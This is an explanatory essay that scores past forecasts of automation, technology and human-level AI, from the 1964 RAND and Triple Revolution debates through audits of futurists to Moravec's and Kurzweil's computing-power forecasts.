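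The overall share of people with jobs rose because far more women took paid work. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share fell from about 94% in the mid-1960s to about 86% now. Economists disagree about the causes, which probably include disability benefits, prison records and the loss of factory jobs, but automation almost certainly contributed. Although the pessimists of 1964 were wrong about the workforce as a whole, they were partly right about men without much education.

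Samuel predicted that the number of factory workers would fall by 1984, but it had risen by then. The drop came after 2000, when manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs in ten years. Competition from Chinese imports was an important cause, along with automation. Samuel correctly predicted that services would provide most of the new jobs, but he was wrong about the four-day week.

Samuel was also right that there would be an unemployment problem, since the rate in 1984 was 7.5%, but it is hard to give him much credit. Unemployment was high mainly because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates steeply to stop inflation, which caused a deep recession. Samuel noticed in 1981 that he had "completely failed to say anything about inflation".

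Average weekly hours have fallen by about 12% since 1964, less than the 20% that a four-day week would require. Much of the fall came from the growth of part-time jobs in shops, restaurants and other services. Factory workers still averaged about 40 hours in 1984, and they do today. Congress never passed a law shortening the work week, which RAND's panelists had thought fairly likely. The panel had also considered a law lowering the retirement age by five years, but in 1983 Congress decided to raise the age for a full public pension gradually from 65 to 67.

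The productivity series contradicts the *Triple Revolution* most strongly. If machines were replacing people at an unprecedented rate, output per hour should also have risen at an unprecedented rate. In American business outside farming, it rose by about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only about 1.4% a year from then until 1990, while computers were spreading. Growth recovered to about 2.4% a year between 1990 and 2007, fell to about 1.5% until 2019 and has been around 2% since. If growth had stayed at 3.5% a year, an hour of work in 2024 would have produced nearly eight times as much as in 1964, but it actually produced a little more than three times as much.

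The same slowdown made the optimists' forecasts less accurate too. US output per person more than doubled between 1964 and 2000, but most Americans still had to work. RAND's automation panel expected that by about 2024 international agreements would use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone in the world a minimum standard of living, but no such agreements exist.

RAND's forecast about office automation is the hardest to score, partly because it is unclear whether "25% of current work force" meant a quarter of all workers or a quarter of those in offices and services. A quarter of all workers was about 17 million people, more than the number of clerical workers in the country. Displacement also doesn't always lead to unemployment, because a clerk whose job disappears may find another. But offices needed more clerks in the 1970s, not fewer. Clerical workers rose from about 15% of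 employed Americans in 1960 to nearly 19% in 1980. Their share has since fallen to a little over a tenth, so the panel may have been right about the direction but wrong about the timing by several decades.

### Late machines and unexpected effects

Many of these forecasts failed because the machines they depended on, such as household robots that could replace cleaners, did not exist yet. Samuel expected teaching machines to improve their methods from experience, but in 1981 he complained that teaching was still labour-intensive. American public schools had about 1.7 million teachers in 1965 and have more than 3 million now.

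Firms can take decades to reorganise around a new machine. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared computers with electric motors. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not drive half of the machinery in American factories until about 1920. The owners of older factories had little reason to scrap steam engines that still worked, and the largest gains came only when engineers designed new buildings to suit electric power. Similarly slow adoption of computers explains part of the disappointing productivity growth of the 1970s and 1980s.

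Computers did arrive in offices and banks, and employment there still rose for a long time, so late arrival can't explain why the forecasts for those workplaces were wrong. Forecasters wrongly assumed that the amount of work would stay the same when they calculated how many people a machine could replace.

Porter (1987), in *A Two‐Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, separated the two effects. Automation reduces the labour that each task needs, but it also increases the number of tasks that people want done. Suppose word processors halve the time it takes to type a report, and managers respond by asking for three drafts where they used to accept one. The typing then takes

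3 × 0.5 = 1.5

times as many hours as before. If managers are content with one draft, it takes half as many. Nobody can tell which will happen by studying the word processor. Porter used a Delphi survey to estimate the balance and forecast modest declines in office work. In the mid-1980s this mattered to a lot of people, since offices were the workplace of about 45 million Americans, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America Offices* (1985). He turned out to be right about secretaries and typists. The number of managers and professionals, most of whom also work in offices, kept growing.

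The economist David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, gives bank tellers as an example. American banks installed about 400,000 cash machines by 2010, which took over much of the tellers' work. The average branch needed over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. Because branches were now cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, increasing the number in cities by over 40%. The two changes nearly cancelled each other out, and the country had slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards, which had become the valuable part of the job once machines handled the rest.

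Lower prices don't always prevent job losses in an industry. Farming became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, and agriculture's share of American jobs fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. Farm workers' children found jobs elsewhere, often in occupations that had not existed before. *New Frontiers* (Autor and colleagues, 2024) compared census lists of job titles and estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that were not on the 1940 list. A 1964 forecast that added up known jobs, such as those at risk in steel mills, was bound to be too gloomy because it could not include future occupations such as web design.

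However, new work may not appear fast enough. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated that between 1947 and 1987 new tasks created roughly as much demand for labour as automation removed. Over the next thirty years automation removed more, and new tasks made up for only about half of the loss. These estimates depend on a model and are open to dispute. If they are about right, the commission's reassuring view was very accurate for its own period but less so after 1987.

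### The dispute over young workers in 2026

The office machines that the RAND panelists imagined are now common, so their question about jobs is open again. Economists argue most about the evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers, to track employment by age in occupations ranked by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. By the August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below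 that of their peers.

The 19% figure compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of the exposed jobs. If each group started with 1,000 young people, the gap would appear if the exposed group shrank to 810 while the other stayed the same. It would also appear if the exposed group stayed at 1,000 while the other grew to about 1,235, without any jobs being lost. The truth may lie anywhere between these two cases, and a policy for replacing lost jobs would make little sense in the second.

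The timing makes the cause hard to identify. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, and technology companies were beginning to cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Software companies employ many young people in exposed jobs, so a slump in software would look a lot like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which should remove the effect of a bad year for the whole firm, and they still found a gap when they left out technology companies. A software slump alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still arise if firms of all kinds protect their experienced staff when money is tight and stop hiring beginners in office jobs first.

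In Denmark, by contrast, the effects of chatbots on pay and hours were close to zero. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, and many said this saved them time. The records end in 2024, though, and the systems of 2026 can do far more. An average over workers of all ages could also hide a change that affects only beginners.

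The most plausible reading is that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations by an amount that nobody can yet measure well. Even a perfect measurement would not establish the long-term effect, because payroll records show who has a job now but can't show whether the missing beginners will be hired later, have moved into other work or will have worse careers for decades. The effect of automation on an occupation can change long after it begins, as it did for bank tellers. An economist who studied them in 2000, when cash machines had been spreading for more than twenty years, would have found that automation had not reduced their employment. Since 2010, customers have moved to banking on their phones, banks have closed branches, and the number of tellers has fallen by about a third.

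## Later audits of what futurists predicted

People tend to remember forecasts that were famous or badly wrong, so remembered forecasts are poor evidence of how well people usually predict. An auditor can reduce this problem by scoring every prediction in a whole list or a large body of someone's writing. Several people have done this for mid-century technology forecasts, most of which were not about intelligent machines.

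### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

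Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently grade all hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the scale: 1 ("Bingo") meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong", and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

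The judges gave their best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and many uses of lasers. The four forecasts with the worst grades were cheap ground-based missile defence, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years.

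The pass mark was stricter than it looks. Suppose six judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other two gave it a 3. The average is

(6 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 2.25,

so the forecast fails, although three-quarters of the judges thought it had come true. It could pass only if some of them also found it remarkable, which is a different question. The true share may therefore be a little above 45%. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same hundred items himself, trying to be tough, and decided that 49% had clearly happened by the end of the century. He thought another 25% were close but did not count them. A more generous scorer could have reported 74% from the same grades.

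Some of the disagreement comes from the wording. Albright's judges agreed most about plain statements, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe almost any new kind of exercise class.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

A forecaster who was right 45% of the time was overconfident only if they expected to do better. Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for any single item. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations would happen, or that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood" of happening, which Muehlhauser thinks could mean a probability as low as 65%.

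To choose between these readings, he used a shorter list in the same book. It names 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener considered "substantially less likely" than the hundred, and describes them as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so the factor of five gives odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. As probabilities, these are

1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17% and 5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%.

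If each of the hundred innovations was more likely than anything on the shorter list, each had a probability above 83%, and Kahn and Wiener expected more than 83 of them to happen. That would be extreme overconfidence compared with that of untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions, who are usually right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

This inference assumes that Kahn and Wiener used their numbers carefully, which forecasters of the time often didn't, as with I. J. Good's "± 10". "Give or take a factor of five" may have been a loose way of saying that some of the 25 were much likelier than others. The probabilities on the two lists could also overlap, with the least likely of the hundred at 70% and the most likely of the 25 at 80%. Muehlhauser himself found it hard to imagine that anyone expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true,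 and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

But the charge of overconfidence survives the milder reading. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item 83%, their Brier score was

0.45 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.83 − 0)² ≈ 0.39.

Assigning 65% to every item gives a Brier score of about 0.29. Both this and the previous score are worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every item. If the list of "very likely" innovations was a forecast, the forecasters were overconfident, though it is uncertain by how much.

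Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on the shorter list, which meant a probability between 17% and 83% by 2000. Their forecast was more cautious than Minsky's "within a generation" from the same year, but its range was so wide that it could hardly have been wrong.

### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright also sorted the hundred innovations into nine fields, among them health, defence, aerospace, materials and the environment. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than about 50%.

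He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper for years. Each fall in cost let more people experiment with the technology, and their improvements kept the trend going. The Hudson Institute's futurists also expected human hibernation, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities, but those technologies showed no similar trend.

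This explanation is convincing for the items the judges liked best, since a falling price helps predict when most businesses will be able to afford a computer. It is much less useful for predicting when somebody will work out how to program one to understand a sentence. Arthur Samuel's forecasts and those of RAND's automation panel split in the same way. So the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to forecasts of human-level machines, unless one thinks that enough computing power more or less produces intelligence by itself.

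A larger audit gives some support to Albright's advice to follow trends. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, examined 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the 1964 RAND report. It extracted 769 forecasts, on subjects from farming to the world economy and all looking at least ten years ahead, and established the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's lead time on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, that allows about ten years each way. Simon and Newell's chess prediction fails even under this generous rule, which would have counted it as a success at any time from 1964 to 1970.

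Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and every method did better than uninformed guesses. Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. By contrast, nearly all the early forecasts of machine intelligence gave dates that were too soon. But timing error can be measured only for events that have happened. Human hibernation hasn't, so a forecast of it can't count as too early, and the even balance Mullins found may partly reflect the exclusion of such forecasts.

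### Arb's audit of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics replied that nobody can predict anything useful so far ahead. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to test this objection against the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose these three by searching online for "the Big Three of science fiction", a phrase he vaguely remembered.

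Arb gathered about a third of the three men's nonfiction and ignored their novels and stories. Its staff searched the texts for predictions and worked with contractors to grade each one as right or wrong, with a third grade for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average lead time of the same writer's dated ones. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a "prescient" prediction with no trend to go on. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of their feedback.

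Karnofsky's figures cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and his hit rates exclude ambiguous predictions. The table also shows the hit rate if all ambiguous predictions are counted as wrong. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate if they count as wrong | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
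| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke was right about as often, but many of his correct predictions were only that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein did badly, and several of his correct predictions were ones like there being no time travel. He also predicted in one place that the common cold would still have no cure, and in another that it would have been conquered.

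Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He thinks people who forecast AI now put in far more effort than the three writers did, so even a hit rate like Asimov's would justify taking them seriously. He had a stake in this conclusion, but he published the figures a critic needs to dispute it. His way of choosing the writers is better than picking famous prophets, but it may not remove selection bias completely, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly was probably less likely to become a classic.

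### Luu's much lower scores

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer notes that not everyone accepts this kind of scoring and cites the engineer Dan Luu, who did his own audit. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. Ray Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

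Because everyone on the list had done so badly, Luu added some people he remembered as good at predicting, and admitted that this choice was not independent. The programmer Steve Yegge had got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets. Luu thought the good predictors knew their subjects in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. That may be true, but his comparison can't test it, because he chose people he remembered for having been right.

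Luu and Karnofsky scored different people, so their figures could both be correct. They also disagreed about how to score near misses. Luu counts them as misses, whereas Karnofsky leaves them out, and both leave out predictions that are too ambiguous to judge. Scoring rules make a large difference to the hit rate for some subsets. Of Asimov's predictions about what technology could do, Arb graded 11 as right, 4 as wrong and 8 as ambiguous or near misses. The hit rate is 73% (11 of 15) without those eight and 48% (11 of 23) if they all count as wrong, and Luu's rule would give a figure in between.

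But the treatment of near misses can't explain most of the gap between Asimov's 44% and Dixon's 10%. A few examples from Arb's data show how much also depends on what a scorer accepts as a prediction, and on how he reads it:

- Arb graded as "unambiguously right" a passage that asks whether computers might make professional sports less interesting. Luu objected that it is a series of questions, and that nothing could have made it false.
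- Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first graded this as right, apparently because autopilots and airborne military command posts exist. A reader complained, and Arb decided to change the grade to "ambiguous". The reader wanted "wrong", since no central computer flies the planes. Under Karnofsky's rule, an ambiguous grade removes the prediction from the hit rate, so it doesn't count against Heinlein.
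- In 1949 Heinlein wrote that "interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door", cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean trips that ordinary people could buy, and graded it as wrong. The science-fiction writer John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, called it accurate, because robot probes do travel between planets and people are willing to pay for those. Arb's reading is better, since the sentence comes in the middle of a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon.
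- Asimov expected the 2014 World's Fair to show life-size ballet inside a slowly turning transparent cube. Arb graded this as wrong, and there was no 2014 World's Fair. But a virtual-reality headset available to developers that year could show a life-size dancer from any angle, so a scorer who cares about what a device does might give some credit.

Luu is right that many of Arb's items are too vague to count as forecasts in the modern sense, and one of the people who collected them agreed. Luu's stricter rule is better for deciding whether to rely on a prediction as written. But he did most of the grading himself, and the futurists listed on Wikipedia may have become known for making bold claims, so his figures don't show that anyone who thinks about technology 50 years ahead will be wrong nine times out of ten.

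### A language model as the judge

Arb's audit took about eight weeks, so few people will repeat it by hand for other writers. Jonny Spicer, of the organisation Sage, tried to automate two steps, finding predictions and grading them, on a single newspaper article by Asimov. His first choice of model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found 6 predictions on one run and 17 on another. A later model, o1, was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17.

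In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model found 15 predictions where Arb had 14. Ten of Arb's matched the model's, and the model gave seven of those the same grade. It missed a prediction about a space station and another about a return to the Moon, probably because it had merged them with similar ones. Its grades were generally harsher than Arb's, so Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer.

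That adjustment weakens the evidence from the agreement, because a model adjusted towards Arb's opinions is not an independent check on them. Ten predictions are also far too few, since a model that agreed with Arb only half the time in the long run would still match seven or more grades out of ten about one time in six. Newer models could probably do the reading more reliably, and they would at least apply the same rule to every writer. Using them would not settle whether a near miss should count, which is most of what Luu and Karnofsky disagree about.

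### Hit rates without a baseline

None of these hit rates measures how much a forecaster knew, because a hit rate also depends on how obvious the predictions were at the time. Suppose well-informed people in 1967 had given the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list an average chance of 20%. They would have expected about 20 of the hundred to happen, and a list on which 45 did would show impressive foresight. If their average had been 70%, the same result would mean that Kahn and Wiener picked badly. Muehlhauser points out that nobody seems to have asked such people for their estimates. Caplan's perfect record has the same problem, since he mostly bets against claims that he considers reckless. His 23 wins are good evidence that he recognises bad bets, but not that he could have predicted new technology such as the smartphone.

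Arb's difficulty ratings were meant to fill this gap, but the scorers assigned them when they could already know the outcomes. The figures suggest that this may have affected the ratings. Difficult predictions should come true less often than easy ones. Heinlein's did, but 58% of Clarke's difficult predictions came true, compared with 45% of his others. For Asimov, the figures are 48% and 42%. With so few difficult predictions, this could be chance. But the top of the scale is labelled "prescient", a word people normally use only for someone who turned out to be right, so a scorer may have rated some predictions as difficult partly because they had come true.

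An auditor can construct a baseline afterwards for a quantity that people were already measuring. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as written. In 1972 it was about 327 and had been rising by a little under one part per million a year. Extending that trend would have given roughly 353 for 2000, a miss of 17, whereas the forecast missed by 10. The forecast was therefore still informative, because it was closer than the trend. Nobody can make the same comparison for human hibernation or a thinking machine, because in 1967 there was no series of measurements to extend.

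## Collections of AI dates and forecasts from computing power

According to an old joke, human-level AI has been twenty years away ever since people started working on it. If so, forecasters name a date about twenty years ahead whatever the year, and their dates don't indicate how close human-level AI is. Good in 1959 and Simon in 1960 both looked twenty years ahead, but two forecasts are too few to establish a pattern. Testing the claim requires dated forecasts from many people over many years.

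### The 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection that two researchers compiled for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The collection held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave dates for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of any range, and if a forecaster named a year with a 50% probability, he used that year.

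Of the 62 forecasts labelled as coming from experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They had expected this because experts tend to do well only at tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

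One cynical explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but late enough that he may have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

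The cluster itself is real but modest, since nearly two-thirds of the dates fell outside it. Some of it may also come from the way Armstrong coded the statements. If he read "within forty years" as a range, its midpoint was twenty years ahead, whatever the forecaster meant. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, admitted that such phrases needed judgement calls and encouraged readers to make their own estimates. (He is in the collection himself, as a non-expert who in 2007 had predicted AI for 2207. He no longer stood by the date.)

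### The misread column

The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the two men had apparently misread a column headed "expert authority". It was one of eight that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, for example by a model or a philosophical argument. A mark in it seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on unexplained intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The column had exactly 62 marks, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala thought they must have misread it.

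So an AI researcher who gave reasons for his date could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote the disputed *Life* article of 1970, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Grace found only about ten labels that were obviously dubious for this reason, so the "experts" probably did know somewhat more on average. But the groups were too mixed up for a comparison to mean much. The 2014 follow-up paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the finding because it came out before the correction, so anyone who cites either paper for the finding is repeating an error.

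Armstrong then redid the breakdown using four groups that AI Impacts had defined. The table adds median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which cover only forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
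| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The median date for "everyone else" is now fifty years later than for AI researchers, while the medians for futurists and AGI researchers are about twenty years earlier. These differences don't show which group was right. People who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of it, so AGI researchers would be more optimistic than average even if nobody distorted their views.

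The groups are also tiny, since the percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers. By chance alone, the AGI researchers would lead by at least this much about one time in nine. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "everyone else". The preference looks weak among the other AI researchers, since nearly three-quarters of them gave dates outside that range.

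### Whose forecasts ended up in the collection

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts later cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few forecasts, for a final total of 65.

Muehlhauser sorted these 65 forecasts by origin and found that most came from a few circles. He counted 5 pre-1971 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. Those counts add up to 75, not 65. The "29" is probably a slip for 19, because he also wrote that the three named categories make up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65.

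The 1990s futurists and the interviews are connected through MIRI. Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been very active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. MIRI's contractors probably found the forecasts that were easiest for people in their circle to find. Muehlhauser found several that the collection lacked just by reading histories of AI.

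The collection has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. That is too little evidence from those years to test the joke that people have always said AI is twenty years away.

People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusual. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, often by around a decade, probably because people with exciting dates are more eager to announce them. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including surveys.

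### Whether the date keeps receding

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a forecast and its lead time. This fits a roughly constant lead time, typically thirty years, whereas lead times would have shrunk if forecasters had always named the same calendar year. The evidence is weak, because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another.

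All six forecasts from before 1980 had lead times below the thirty-year median. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance of all six falling below would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. So the founders who spoke in public were more optimistic than later forecasters, but the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were not, since their median answer was probably about forty years ahead.

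AI Impacts also rejects the argument that recent forecasts must be bad because they resemble failed ones. If three people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, then by 2011 all three forecasts from 1980 would have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of those six failures would have had a lead time of ten years, compared with a third of all the forecasts. If forecasters' habits don't change, failed forecasts will have shorter lead times than the rest. In the real data the two groups looked alike, which suggests that habits did change, or that 15 failures are too few to tell.

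Even a date that keeps receding can be reasonable. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year puts its median date twenty years ahead, because

(1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.5.

If twenty years pass without machine intelligence and the forecaster has learned nothing else, her median date is again twenty years ahead, which is consistent with her earlier forecast. But after sixty years without it, she should doubt her estimate of 3.4% a year, since that estimate implied only a one-in-eight chance of such a long wait.

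### Moravec's calculation

Most of these dates came from people's sense of how the field was going, but for the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, forecasters estimated how much computing the brain does and then calculated when computers would do as much. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, like each new generation of chips, and people can often predict it fairly well. Insight requires an idea nobody has had yet. They gave the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still open in 2012, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. A forecast from computing power treats AI as a matter of grind, and many who made such forecasts never argued for that assumption.

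Moravec's reason came from his work in the early 1970s, when he was programming a mainframe computer to judge depth from pairs of pictures and the machine was far too slow to do even that in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec came to believe that computing power was what was missing.

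*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than the brain. It said engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

Twenty years later he started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the calculation goes as follows:

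1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

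The best supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS. An ordinary personal computer managed perhaps 500, which was too little by a factor of 200,000. That is between 17 and 18 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months at the same price, a cheap machine would reach the target in

1998 + 17.6 × 1.5 ≈ 2024.

This agrees with *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which forecast the 2020s for cheap machines.

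The fourth step is the least certain, because nobody knows whether a gram of the brain's cortex does as much computing as a gram of retina. But the date is not very sensitive to it. If the brain needed a hundred times more computing than Moravec thought, the date would be about ten years later, since a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. The assumed rate of doubling matters just as much. The date becomes 2033 with one doubling every two years, and 2016 with one every year.

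### How the hardware and the intelligence turned out

Moravec's 1978 hardware forecast was too early. A typical computer then did about a million steps a second, so his target was about a trillion, which the fastest supercomputer did not reach until 1996. His 1998 forecast was very good. A graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions. A graphics card is also fast only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, but running a neural network is that kind of work.

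The forecast about intelligence is harder to judge. In 1978 Moravec expected too much too soon. His later premise, that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster machines, has held up much better than McCarthy's view. In the 1980s researchers already knew the method used to train the neural networks behind current systems, but it became powerful only with far more computing power and data. There were also new ideas, such as the network design that nearly all language models have used since 2017, so more computing power and data may not have been enough on their own.

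The calculation also left out learning. Moravec estimated the computing needed to *run* a mind, but training a network takes vastly more than running it. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer with exactly the power that Moravec assigned to the brain would need over 6,000 years to perform them. The cheap machine he predicted arrived on time and can run a decent language model that somebody else trained in a data centre. But it doesn't match the "overall human behavior" he had set out to estimate, and robots still can't do ordinary housework.

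Bostrom (1998) used the same kind of argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. That period does not end until about 2033.

### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on text and speech recognition, made the method famous in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second for each connection:

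10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶.

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars (about $6,000 in 2019 dollars) to reach it by 2019.

Computers in 2019 fell short of the forecast. *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, cites an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 in its fastest version and did 11 trillion operations a second, about 1,800 times too few. That desktop is a poor choice, because four of the best consumer graphics cards of 2019 cost about $5,000 and together did some 54 trillion operations a second, though this was still too few by a factor of about 370. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

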